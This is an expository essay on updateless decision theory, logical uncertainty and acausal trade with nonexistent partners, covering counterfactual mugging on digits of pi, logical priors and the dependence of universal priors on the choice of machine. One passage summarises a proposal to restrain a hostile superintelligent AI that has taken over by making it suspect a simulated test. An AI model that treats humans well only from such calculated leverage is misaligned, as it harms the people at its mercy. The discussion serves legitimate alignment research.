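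B's preferences are harder to make sense of, because B doesn't exist anywhere. One of Nesov's critics argued that a preference is part of a person, like an arm or a leg, so if the person doesn't exist, neither does the preference. Nesov replied that we can estimate how much a hypothetical person's leg would weigh and build a bridge strong enough to hold that person. Nesov regards a preference as abstract information about which of two things is better. With that information, you can work out which option is better according to the preference, whether or not anyone holds it.

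The critic answered that we don't count hypothetical votes in an election. Nesov said that this was a separate matter, because one can know how people would have voted without counting their votes.

A needs only that distinction to describe its trade. To work out what B would have given in return for staples, A has to know that B would have wanted them. A doesn't have to care about satisfying B's preference for its own sake, just as an engineer doesn't have to care about the hypothetical person on the bridge. A would act to satisfy its own preference, which is the preference of an agent that exists.

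But this doesn't show that A has the right kind of preference. As with the person who wants whales to survive, ranking the worlds isn't enough, because A must also be willing to give something up for paperclips in a world it knows isn't actual.

### Paying for things that never happen

A defender of the trade can point out that sensible people often spend money or effort on benefits in outcomes that never occur. Most insured houses never burn down, and most journeys with a seat belt on don't end in a crash. We don't usually think the insurance or the seat belt was a waste, though it might seem so if only actual outcomes mattered.

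The actualist can reply that people buy insurance while the outcome is still open. A homeowner who cares only about what will actually happen still has a reason to buy it, because they don't know whether there will be a fire. After a year without a fire, nobody would pay to insure their house for that year. A is in the same position once it has seen how the coin landed. The actualist can therefore approve of ordinary insurance, and of trades with partners who may exist, without approving of A's trade.

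The defender could change the example so that the insurer sends its bill afterwards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a $200,000 house will burn down this year. An insurer who can reliably predict what people will do covers the full loss, but only for homeowners who would pay $1,000 at the end of a year without a fire. Being someone who would pay is worth $1,010 on average, which is $2,000 in expected coverage minus $990 in expected payments. To remove the usual reasons for paying, suppose the homeowner never agreed to this arrangement and the insurer is about to close for good.

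Counterfactual mugging resembles fire insurance that is billed at the end of the year. If there was no fire, a homeowner who cares only about what actually happened won't pay the bill, but one who still cares how they would have fared in a fire may pay it.

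## Can the partner live in a logically impossible world?

A homeowner whose house didn't burn down knows that it could have, and agent A knows that the coin could have landed the other way. But some partners couldn't have existed however any coin landed, because their existence depends on a false mathematical claim. An agent may still have reason to trade with them, because it may have to settle the terms before it has done the mathematics that would distinguish them from partners who do exist.

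### Being unsure of a digit of pi

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks the reader for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten digits a chance of about one in ten, even though nobody had proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits appear equally often in pi. But the digit isn't random, because the definition of pi determines it. People are uncertain only because they haven't calculated it.

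Ordinary probability theory has no place for this kind of uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be just as certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi. In the comments on the 2012 LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one participant therefore thought that nobody could consistently give the millionth digit a 50% chance of being odd. Another answered that this is inconsistent only for someone who has worked out every consequence of the axioms, and that early physicists likewise broke no rule by giving Newton's laws a high probability before they had evidence against them.

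A third participant imagined a safe whose combination you can find by solving a hard calculation. Someone standing in front of the safe has ordinary uncertainty about its contents and logical uncertainty about the answer to the calculation, but the two feel the same to them.

Yuan's post introduces logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats the probabilities as market prices for bets on the statements, and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. An agent that uses such a method can start with even odds on a distant digit and move to certainty once it has a proof. The method gives the agent probabilities at each stage, but doesn't determine whether its policy should follow the early odds or the late ones.

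### A mugging on a digit

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have given up the $100 on an even digit. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as with the coin. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a logical truth couldn't have been different.

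Omega can find out what someone would do if a coin landed tails by simulating a person who sees tails. How to do the same for a digit is less clear. The 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd, so Omega has to decide whether the player would have paid if it had been even. Suppose the player is a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega just runs the program, the program calculates 5 and pays, so Omega awards the prize. Had the digit been even, the same program would have kept its $100. Nate Soares later noted that the best policy against an Omega this naive is to calculate the digit and pay only when Omega would be giving out the prize.

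Nesov's Omega uses a less naive method. It finds the part of the program that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with "even" and runs the rest. The altered program keeps its money, so it wins no prize. This involves no contradiction, because the altered program is a valid program with a wrong answer in it.

One reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. The reader argued that there is no objective answer even for the 10,001st digit, because the result depends on how someone wrote Omega. An agent that knew the details could rewrite itself so that Omega reached the conclusion the agent wanted. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in difficulty. A mind's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one procedure, which Omega can replace, but whether 1 is even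 affects so much of the mind's reasoning that it is hard to see what to change.

Dai suggested that the puzzle might be about an agent's uncertainty over its own code. An agent that calculates an even digit can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has altered its code to make it look even, so it should act as if it didn't know, and pay. This agent can still believe that a logical truth couldn't have been otherwise. But it pays because it may be the altered copy, whose payment brings in real money. This is another version of the bet that one is in a simulation, and it doesn't require the agent to care about an impossible world.

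### Two universes and the millionth digit

Dai turned the puzzle into a trade in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). You wake up as an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega tells you that it gave you control of the universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a different universe and given it to an agent that wants only staples. You check the digit and find that it is odd.

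| Millionth digit of pi | Who controls the universe | Result if the controller keeps it | Result if the controller hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, as it is | Paperclip agent | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Even, which is impossible | Staple agent | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

Each universe is far better at producing what its controller doesn't want. A staple agent now asks you for control. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whichever of you got the universe would hand it to the other. At even odds, that agreement was worth 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips on average, ten billion times more than the 5 × 10⁹ from keeping control. Now that you know the digit, honouring the agreement would leave you with no paperclips instead of ten billion.

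In this case the staple agent exists and would get real staples, so the complaint that nobody benefits doesn't apply. But the universe in which the staple agent returns the favour doesn't exist, and a paperclip agent has no other reason to give anything up.

Dai asked how far this argument extends. If you should honour a deal you would have made before learning the millionth digit, perhaps you should also honour one you would have made before learning that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. But if the staple agent is wrong, it isn't clear that you should have accepted the deal even before you knew the digit.

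Dai gave the practical example of two people who are building an AI together and disagree about its goals. They could fix a compromise now by giving each person's goals a certain weight. But they don't yet know how efficiently the AI could achieve either set of goals, which is partly a mathematical question, so the weights will probably look wrong later. Or they could give the AI both sets of goals and let it work out a fair bargain when it knows more. If the staple agent's reasoning is right, it may be better for them to bargain as if they knew even less than they do. A commenter saw the same choice facing a single person with conflicting desires, who might do well to think more about what each desire involves before merging them.

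### Does a calculation differ from a coin toss?

Nesov first answered Dai that the agent should keep the universe. In Nesov's view, updateless agents coordinate using what they all know, and each then adds its own observations. The two sides of an ordinary mugging have seen different results of the toss, so they can't use the result to coordinate. But anyone can calculate pi, so both sides know the digit. A plan that takes it into account gives no weight to the universe in which the digit is even.

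On this view, an agent learns from a coin toss which possible world it is in, but the other worlds remain possible. A calculation can show that a world the agent had considered was never possible. If that is right, someone could consistently accept a trade with a merely possible partner and reject one with an impossible partner.

Dai answered by changing the order of events. In his version, Omega explains the whole arrangement before you can calculate the digit, and lets you replace yourself with an agent that will hand over the universe. Given the odds you assign at that point, the replacement looks like an excellent idea. If you would make it, it seems odd that an agent who reasons well should need to replace itself.

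Nesov then changed position more than once. At one point Nesov reasoned that the agent who loses the universe can bargain only while the winner doesn't know that it has won. On this view, learning the digit strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, so it wouldn't be paradoxical if the agents could no longer get the larger prize. But this means that both agents expect to do worse if they learn the digit, whatever it turns out to be, and information doesn't normally have that effect. In the end Nesov admitted to being confused about the problem, as did another participant.

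Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* tries to show that an agent has to treat digits of pi like coin flips. Suppose an AI can't yet calculate the millionth digit and has to write a program that will face the mugging later, when the calculation will be easy. The AI keeps whatever the program wins. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so the AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that bets on digits of pi at sensible odds will accept, so the program will pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

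Slepnev found this conclusion startling. It seems to imply that an updateless agent should start with fixed weights on mathematical possibilities and keep using them even after discovering that some of those possibilities are impossible.

The argument does show what program the AI should write. But the AI, like the designer who programs a paperclip machine before the toss, can expect a profit by its own current odds. The program would have no such expectation, so it has to be written to pay. A participant in the thread made a similar distinction, saying that a fixed prior over mathematics is probably right for deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question of what theory one should follow oneself.

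Armstrong considers a mugging in which Omega asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323. For a moment you may be unsure of the product, and you could commit to paying then. Armstrong thinks you should obviously check the product instead. He says the same of non-mathematical facts that you can easily look up or remember, such as something about a favourite book.

Armstrong's example is convincing partly because Omega has already asked for the money. Omega never lies and asks only if the product is 323, so you can infer the answer from the request before you start multiplying. In Dai's revised story, Omega explains the terms without revealing who has won. Someone who insists on calculating first gives up a policy worth 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips by their own odds. Armstrong can agree that they should commit, since he accepts that agents profit from committing early enough. His argument against paying when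 you already know the answer is therefore compatible with Dai's argument against waiting until you know it.

### Caring about both cases

Another LessWrong participant used a test to defend giving weight to impossible cases. You care about a hypothetical case if you would pay a penny today, whatever the facts turn out to be, to stop your loved ones from dying in that case. You would pay a penny to protect them in the case where some distant digit of pi is even, and another in the case where it is odd, though you know that one of the two is impossible. If you had to choose a decision theory in a hurry, you wouldn't want one that ignored either case.

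This example shows that we can sensibly give weight to an impossible case while we don't know which case is impossible, but not that we should still do so once we know. Few people would pay the second penny after seeing a proof that the digit is even, since their loved ones were never in danger from an odd digit. Stastny, who called it nonsensical to care about an impossible world as one might about a counterfactual one, could accept everything in the example.

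Another objection was that the weights are assigned to the wrong kind of thing. A person can care about what happens in a world, whether or not that world is actual, but "the digit is even" is a sentence, which we use to describe worlds. If no world fits the description, it is hard to say what a person who still gives it weight cares about.

Handing over the universe may be justified without impossible worlds. One commenter pointed out that if reality contains a vast number of universes where Omega plays games like Dai's, paperclip agents will control about half of them and staple agents the rest. A paperclip agent that hands over its universe can then expect real staple agents elsewhere to hand over theirs. But this is ordinary acausal trade with distant partners. Nesov objected that adding other games changes the thought experiment, which is about a single game, and said that anyone who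 wants to include them should put them in the problem description.

### A broker who has not done the calculation

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety discussion, describes how an agent could serve an impossible partner without trading with one. Agent A has a proof that the millionth digit of pi is odd. If A pays $1, agent B, who has a proof that the digit is even, will receive $1,000. But B doesn't exist, since there is no such proof, and Omega hasn't simulated it either. B would like A to pay, but has nothing to offer that A would value.

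The post adds a third agent, C, who hasn't calculated the digit and thinks A and B are equally likely to exist. A and B both know C exists. C can trade with B as it would with any partner that might not exist, and can represent B's interests to A for a fee.

Suppose B would pay C $100 out of its $1,000, and C does A a favour worth $2 in return for A's $1. C expects to gain $49, because it has a 50% chance of receiving $100 and a 50% chance of spending $2. A gains $1 from an agent that exists. Since the digit is odd, C has lost $2, but it made a reasonable bet. A has done what B would have wanted, and neither A nor C has dealt with an agent it knew didn't exist.

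This strengthens the case for such trades, because even an agent that rejects updateless reasoning could take part if it accepts ordinary acausal trade. The argument doesn't depend on pi either, since an agent that hadn't heard how the coin landed could broker the trade between paperclips and staples in the same way.

But C must exist, have something that A wants, and stay ignorant of the digit until it has delivered, because once it calculates the digit it will stop dealing with B. In the simplest version, C is an earlier agent that becomes either A or B when it calculates the digit. All three then have the same goals, which should make negotiation easier. But the arrangement also looks much like a commitment made in advance, which an agent that knew the digit from the start could not have made.

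### Payment for not using a fact

Soares prefers to leave impossible worlds out of the description. On this view, a predictor who bets on a digit of pi is offering to pay people whose decision doesn't depend on the digit. They can calculate the digit as long as they don't base their decision on it. They should compare the payment with the value of the information, meaning how much better they could expect to do by using the digit, and they have to make this comparison without relying on the digit.

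For example, suppose one of two boxes contains $30, and a distant digit of pi determines which. Someone offers you $50 to choose a box by reasoning that doesn't depend on the digit. Guessing would get you $15 on average and calculating the digit would get you $30, so using the digit is worth $15, and you should take the offer. If the prize were $200, using the digit would be worth $100, and you should refuse.

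This gives an answer to Dai's question about how far to go. You can ignore the millionth digit of pi and still make most decisions easily. But you can hardly reason at all without 1 + 1 = 2, and Soares thinks you should send away anyone who asks you to try. Soares is also suspicious of offers that are void if you think about them too hard, and compares them to a contract you may sign only if you don't read the small print. Even with a digit of pi, you need some assurance that nobody chose that digit because its value would put you at a disadvantage.

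In the thread under Slepnev's post, one participant showed how easily someone could rig a game based on a digit of pi. They proposed a reward if the 10¹⁰th digit was 0, 2 or 5, and explained that they chose these numbers because people have ten fingers, and a reward rather than a punishment because "reward" contains an E, the fifth letter of the alphabet. Slepnev would treat this as a 30% chance if the explanation was true and could be checked. The participant agreed, and said that with an honest attempt at randomness they would keep paying even when the digit looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, because nobody could use such a game to drain their money.

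Soares's account makes the size of the sacrifice easier to judge, but a critic can still ask why someone who has seen the digit should keep deciding as if they hadn't. If they lose, they never receive the payment they were promised for ignoring it. Soares also admits to having no full account of how to identify the facts that a piece of reasoning depends on.

### Weights for impossible worlds

An agent that keeps its early odds on mathematics needs a prior that covers impossible worlds. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes three attempts to construct one, made with Paul Christiano and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The group wanted an agent that would pay in a mugging on a digit of pi but would still calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet.

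They first tried building mathematical theories one axiom at a time, choosing at random between each new axiom and its negation, and checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. A theory could therefore survive and receive some weight if only a long proof would reveal its contradiction. But sometimes both the axiom and its negation quickly led to a contradiction, and the process got stuck.

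Next they gave each theory a score between 0 and 1 for how many consistency checks it would pass. They could then find out what would follow from a false claim by looking at the highest-scoring theory that included it. But several theories can share the top score and disagree. Under this definition, the standard axioms of arithmetic implied both that they are consistent and that they aren't.

The third attempt used the length of proofs. A false premise implies everything, but using it to prove an arbitrary conclusion requires first proving that the premise is false. If the premise is that the billionth digit of pi is even, that may require calculating a billion digits. So one can add the premise to arithmetic and sample valid proofs at random, with short proofs much more likely than long ones. Nearly all the sampled proofs will draw sensible conclusions from the premise without deriving a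 contradiction. The probability that paying leads to a certain result is then the share of proofs that reach it, among those that start from paying and reach some result.

An agent that gave equal weight to an even and an odd digit would still accept an ordinary bet at even odds without calculating the digit. Slepnev fixed this by having the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer. The best program for a mugging pays, while the best one for a bet calculates the digit and bets accordingly, so it wins whether the digit is even or odd.

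Slepnev considered this attempt successful, "given a suitable prior", but the method shows how to use the prior's weights on different theories, not how to choose them. It also works best for premises that take a long time to refute. From a premise like 2 + 2 = 5, proofs of absurd conclusions are as short as proofs of sensible ones.

### When to stop calculating

The agent also has to decide when in its reasoning to choose its policy. If it chooses too early, it may know so little mathematics that it gives great weight to worlds nobody would take seriously and hands control to agents in them. If it waits too long, it will know the digit and lose the benefit of the deal.

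*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent choose its policy using an early stage of a logical inductor, then let the policy respond to what later stages discover. At the early stage, the agent is still ignorant enough to believe that its choice is correlated with a predictor's. But someone has to decide how early that stage should be.

Choosing a policy for future calculations is also harder than choosing one for future coin tosses. Before a toss, an agent can write down what to do on heads and on tails, and its later self only has to look up the answer. But the agent can't list every theorem it might one day prove, so it has to choose a program that will reason further than it can, without fully understanding what that program will do. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* compares this to the position of people who want a more powerful AI to carry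 out their wishes, and ranks the problem among the central open problems in decision theory.

One suggestion in Slepnev's thread is that a digit of pi can serve as a coin only if it is harder to work out than the agent's own policy. Even a causal agent would not have committed to a deal that depended on whether 1 equals 1, because it would have known the answer before it could commit. This seems a sensible way to exclude the silliest cases, but it makes the terms of a trade depend on how long certain proofs happen to be. Another participant asked why an agent should lose a prize just because somebody found a short proof about a digit.

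### Reasoning from a false premise

To decide whether to hand over its universe, the paperclip agent has to work out what the staple agent would have done if the millionth digit had been even. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. On a standard account, "if P had been true, Q would have been true" holds when Q is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds and the conditional is automatically true, so it is true both that the staple agent would have handed over its universe and that it would have kept it.

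Even simple counterpossibles can be hard to settle. A reader of Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Ordinary long multiplication gives 38, because you multiply the 3 in 13 by 3 and then add 30. But someone who multiplied in binary might never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9, so it isn't clear what they would get. The answer seems to depend on the method as well as the false premise.

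One participant in Slepnev's thread took the point further for the mugging. If the digit is really odd, there may be no answer to what you would have done if it had been even and you had verified this, because careful verification would have shown you that it was odd. Slepnev agreed that Omega has as much trouble with the impossible case as the player does, and that describing the problem was beginning to look as hard as solving it. Dai thought the bargaining version escaped this difficulty because it doesn't specify in advance how the staple agent assesses you. Anyone who wants to solve that version will still have to explain how the agent does this.

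Kocurek is more optimistic. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* describes three approaches from the philosophical literature. One adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by similarity to ours. Another extends diagrams of cause and effect to include mathematical facts, so that you can change one fact and see which others depend on it. The third treats a counterpossible as a supposition about what words mean. To suppose that a certain digit is even, you consider an interpretation of the terms that would make the sentence true, and then see what else would be true under that interpretation.

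The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worried that probabilities would break down when you suppose something logically impossible. If you suppose that a claim is both true and false, the claim and its negation each seem to get a probability of 1, although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" in the agent's reasoning needn't mean what it means in the rules of probability. A theorist can still assign probabilities that obey the usual rules to someone who reasons strangely about "not".

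Kocurek also argues that functional decision theory often doesn't need counterpossibles. Under the theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output, which is mathematically impossible for any particular algorithm. But few people know which algorithm they use, so they can suppose that their algorithm, whatever it is, had been a different one, which is possible. Only an agent that is certain of its own algorithm, such as an AI that can read its source code, has to suppose that a mathematical function gave an output it doesn't give.

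Nesov had found a similar way around the problem for digits. If Omega picked the digit's position at random, "the digit that Omega picked" could have been odd, because Omega could have picked a different position. The bet is then exactly like a coin toss, and the other world is merely possible. But this doesn't help if Omega would have used the millionth digit whatever happened.

Kocurek concludes that the problem of counterpossibles is solvable but the best solution remains open. People could reinterpret a false sentence in vastly many ways, yet they somehow consider only a few reasonable ones. Two traders would have to consider the same few, or at least ones that gave the same result. Otherwise the paperclip agent may hand over its universe to a partner who, by the partner's own reckoning, would never have reciprocated.

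### Simulations with altered mathematics

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (April 2025) proposes a way to make agents take seriously the possibility that their mathematics is wrong. No simulation can make 2 + 2 equal 5, but a sufficiently advanced civilisation could edit the minds of the beings it simulates so that they believed false mathematics and never noticed the contradictions. If one did notice, the simulators could rewind it to an earlier moment and try again.

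The proposal concerns the mathematical and logical facts that help determine which kind of agent ends up ruling a universe, such as how hard it is to make a superintelligent AI share its creators' values. The simulators could alter an agent's beliefs about those facts to convince it that it was bound to become the most powerful being in existence, then watch how it treated weaker agents. If it spared them some resources, the simulators would reveal themselves and reward it with much more from the world outside. If it was cruel, they would reward it less, but they wouldn't punish it harshly because they might be in such a test themselves.

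The author hopes that a future AI hostile to humans could not rule out being in one of these tests, even if it had an apparent proof that humans always lose. It might then use a tiny share of its universe, such as 0.0000001%, to treat humans well.

If these simulators exist, they are real beings in a possible world, running real computers to test a real agent. The agent's apparent proof that they can't exist may be an error they put in its mind. Like Dai's agent with the altered code, it would be betting on a partner whose existence is uncertain, so the proposal doesn't depend on the agent caring about worlds it knows to be impossible.

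Matolcsi replied that the AI would have no way to know whom to please. The simulators might care about weaker agents, but they could equally be crystal people who want nobody to break rocks. An AI could normally make some progress by assuming that "agent" is a natural concept, but not if it suspects that someone has tampered with its logic. The author answered that the AI should be kind to every weaker agent, since about 10²² stars are within reach and there is room for humans, octopuses and insects. Beings who want others to suffer should be rare, because evolution tends not to produce them.

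Matolcsi thought this still underestimated the difficulty. Beings with a different logic might not have evolved, so we can't tell how many of them enjoy torture. "Be kind to existing agents" might normally be a good first guess about what an unknown partner wants, because it is a short instruction. But beings with a different mathematics might give more weight to longer statements, and their weights might still add up to 1. The author conceded that an AI couldn't even imagine some of these worlds, because its method of imagining them would rely on 2 + 2 being 4.

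Matolcsi still thinks trades across different versions of logic are eventually worth trying, but sees a decent chance that they won't work at all. He would start with partners whose history separated from ours recently and leave the beings for whom 2 + 2 = 5 until last, since he has no idea what they would want from us.

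## Which possible partners count, and who chooses the prior?

Matolcsi's advice to start with partners whose history split off recently has another advantage. When a fair coin toss separates A's world from B's, A can give each world half the weight because the odds are known. Most possible agents have no such known odds, so somebody has to decide how much weight each of them gets. Trade with absent partners depends on that choice much more than trade with real ones does.

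An agent that trades only with partners who may exist can look for evidence about them, and it drops any candidate the evidence rules out. An updateless agent, A, keeps every candidate whose world has a weight above zero in its prior, whatever the evidence later shows. How much A should do for a candidate still depends on what the candidate could make and how closely its policy follows A's, but A multiplies all of this by the weight of the candidate's world. A therefore makes no deal if that weight is zero, but may have to hand over most of what it has if the weight is large enough.

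### Weights from program length

The best-known candidate is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines as the length of the shortest program that computes an object and then halts. If the shortest program for a world is n bits long, the world gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

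This matches the weights Dai uses to divide care between strings of zeros and ones. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gets similar weights from the probability that a computer fed random bits will produce a given output.

In an even exchange, A gains when g/c is greater than p/q, where c is what each agent gives up, g is what it makes for the other, and p and q are the weights of worlds A and B. If the shortest programs for the two worlds have lengths K(A) and K(B), then

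p/q = 2^(K(B) − K(A))

So each extra bit in the program for B's world doubles the return that A needs. With a three-to-one return, A can trade evenly with a partner whose world takes one more bit to describe than A's, but not with one whose world takes two more.

### Twenty bits or fifty

Dai worries about the choice of programming language. In the formal theory, this is the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Suppose the shortest programs for A's and B's worlds are both 20 bits long on one machine. On another, the shortest program for A's world is still 20 bits long, but the one for B's world is 50.

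| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A's world | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Weight of B's world | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion |
| p/q | 1 | 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion |
| Return A needs in an even exchange | More than 1 | More than 1.07 billion |

Better terms from B hardly help. Suppose B offers to turn all its material, enough for 100 staples, into 300 paperclips. On the first machine, A should be willing to give up as many as 300 paperclips in return, which is more than it has. On the second, A should give up no more than about 0.0000003 of a paperclip, even though B's values, resources and policy are the same in both cases.

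Only the difference between the two program lengths affects the terms, so the terms would have stayed the same if the second machine had added 30 bits to both programs. Two worlds that split at a coin toss share their laws and nearly all their history, and their programs differ mainly in the bit that records how the coin landed. Almost any machine will therefore give them similar weights, unless someone has built one of the results into it. The choice of machine matters for partners whose worlds had different laws or a different past.

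Müller shows how far someone could take this. Suppose a string of a million random bits might describe some partner's world. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no short program for it, so its probability is about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Someone could instead choose a computer that prints this string whenever the input is 0, and otherwise drops an initial 1 and runs the rest of the input as the ordinary computer would. This computer is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half. All the other strings lose half their probability but keep their order, so the choice of computer can raise a single partner from almost no weight to most of the total without reordering the rest.

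### Why the constant doesn't help

The usual reply is the invariance theorem. As *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) states it, for any two machines there is a constant C such that, for every string s,

|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| < C

The first machine can run a translator program that imitates the second, so its shortest program for any string exceeds the second machine's by at most the length of the translator. That length is the same for every string.

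But the theorem doesn't guarantee that C is small. In the example, C has to be more than 30. Changing the machine can also lengthen one program while shortening the other, so p/q can shift by a factor of almost 2^(2C). If C is 31, that is about 4.6 billion billion.

The theorem is useful for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that someone who uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence makes only a limited number of mistakes, and that switching machines changes this number by at most a constant. Over a long enough sequence, a fixed number of mistakes stops mattering. A hypothesis that starts behind a rival by a factor of 2³⁰ catches up after 30 observations that are each twice as likely under it as under the rival.

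An updateless agent never gets this benefit, because it keeps using the weights it had before its first observation. No evidence has reduced the constant's effect at that stage, so the full difference between the two machines remains. Matolcsi's milder complaint in *Probabilities are not the right concept* is that even people who do update never have unlimited evidence.

Even with evidence, a bad prior can remain a problem for agents that act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an ideal agent that weights every computable environment by the universal prior and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent believes that if it departs from a certain policy, it will probably never get any reward again. While it follows the policy, it sees the same things whether or not the threat is real, so it never learns that the threat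 is empty. It departs only when it expects almost no reward from following the policy. If "almost no reward" means a thousandth of the maximum, the rigged machine that defines this prior needs only about ten extra bits to run any ordinary program, so a small constant isn't much reassurance about the choice of prior.

An updating agent can reduce this problem by exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability matching its credence in each, and acts as if it were true. But A can't explore B's world, and a theory of trade with nonexistent partners would be unnecessary if it could.

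### Looking for a natural machine

Most people would call Müller's second computer rigged, and Müller tried to express that intuition mathematically. The rigged computer can imitate the ordinary one by adding a single digit to the input, but the ordinary one needs the million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. Unnatural computers, then, may be the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller imagined a random walk in which each computer, fed random bits, turns into one of the computers it can imitate. Each computer would be weighted by the share of time the walk spent at it.

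However, no such shares exist for the set of all computers. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards one, so the walk can continue along the chain forever and never return. Restricting the walk to a smaller set of computers can make it settle, but someone has to choose that set.

Müller thinks every other attempt will fail too, because people can always rename the things they are describing. One physicist might describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, and another might list the velocities first. Both descriptions are accurate, but the strings can differ in complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also treats the choice of machine as a choice of encoding. It is more hopeful, though, since it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural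 than that a Turing machine is.

That may be enough for science. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* looks for natural programming languages that differ from each other only by small constants. But even if such languages agreed to within ten bits, which is negligible when compressing a large file, the probabilities A assigns could still differ by up to a factor of 1,024. In an even exchange with a three-to-one return, a factor of 4 is enough to make the trade a bad one for A.

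### When the partners use different priors

There is also no reason A and B should choose the same machine. A's idea of a natural encoding comes from its own world, and B's would have come from B's world, so each might easily find its own world simpler than the other's.

The trade condition then needs two sets of weights. Let R(A) be the weight A gives its own world divided by the weight it gives B's, and let R(B) be the weight B gives its own world divided by the weight it gives A's. Suppose A gives up a paperclips, B gives up b staples, and each makes g of the other's good for every one of its own that it gives up. A gains when

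g × b > R(A) × a

and B gains when

g × a > R(B) × b

Some pair of amounts satisfies both conditions whenever

R(A) × R(B) < g²

With a shared prior, R(B) is just 1 divided by R(A), so the product is 1 and any return above 1 will do, if each side has enough material. When the priors differ, the required return is the square root of the product:

| R(A) | R(B) | Return needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
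| 9 | 1/9 (shared prior) | More than 1 |
| 2 | 2 | More than 2 |
| 9 | 9 | More than 9 |
| 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ | More than 1.07 billion |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | More than 1/4 |

A three-to-one return can make up for a combined bias of up to about 3.2 bits. If each agent's machine makes its own world two bits simpler than the other's, the combined bias is four bits, so the agents won't trade.

The last row shows that disagreement can also create trades. If each agent gives the other's world four times the weight of its own, each will give up two of its own goods to have one made in the other's world. Someone who weighted the worlds equally would think both agents lose half of what they put in. The trade is like a bet between two people who are each sure the other is wrong, except that nothing will ever show who was right.

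### What could A know about B's prior?

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post, argues that stories about two agents who model each other in detail are badly misleading. An agent knows only what it can infer about its supposed partner from its general model of reality, and there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe. This is a problem even when the partner is real. If the partner doesn't exist, the agent has to work out what prior the partner would have had, and it can weigh the possibilities only by using its own prior. The partner would have had to estimate the agent's prior in the same way.

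With equal weights and a three-to-one return, A should still trade only if there is more than a one-third chance that B would have matched its policy. If A can think of eight equally likely machines that B might have used, and B would have traded on only two of them, the chance is one in four, so A should keep its paperclips.

Armstrong suggests in *Acausal trade* that agents with different priors will mostly trade in simple preferences, because those are likely to come up whichever prior an agent uses. A wish for staples is easier for a stranger to guess than a wish for a certain style of opera. He also notes that an agent A may be confident that agents like B are its best partners but still have trouble trading, because it expects them to conclude that agents like A are too rare to bother with.

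### Partners who want the opposite

If A includes B on its list because B would have wanted staples, then A should presumably also include Z, an agent that would have wanted as few staples as possible. If every possible agent has an opposite like this, perhaps their demands cancel and A can ignore them all.

They cancel only if they are equal in more than direction. Let z be the weight of Z's world, and suppose Z would make h paperclips if A's policy is to make no staples. If both partners' policies depend on A's, making staples is better for A than refusing by

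q × g − z × h − p × c

The two offers cancel when q × g equals z × h. A then keeps its material, since making staples would use up material it could make into paperclips. But if Z's world has less weight, or Z could have made fewer paperclips, A may still do better by making staples for B. With weights of 0.4 for A's world, 0.4 for B's and 0.2 for Z's, with both partners offering 3 paperclips and A giving up 1, making staples comes out ahead by 0.2 weighted paperclips. If Z's policy wouldn't have depended on A's, Z's wishes don't affect the calculation, however strong they are.

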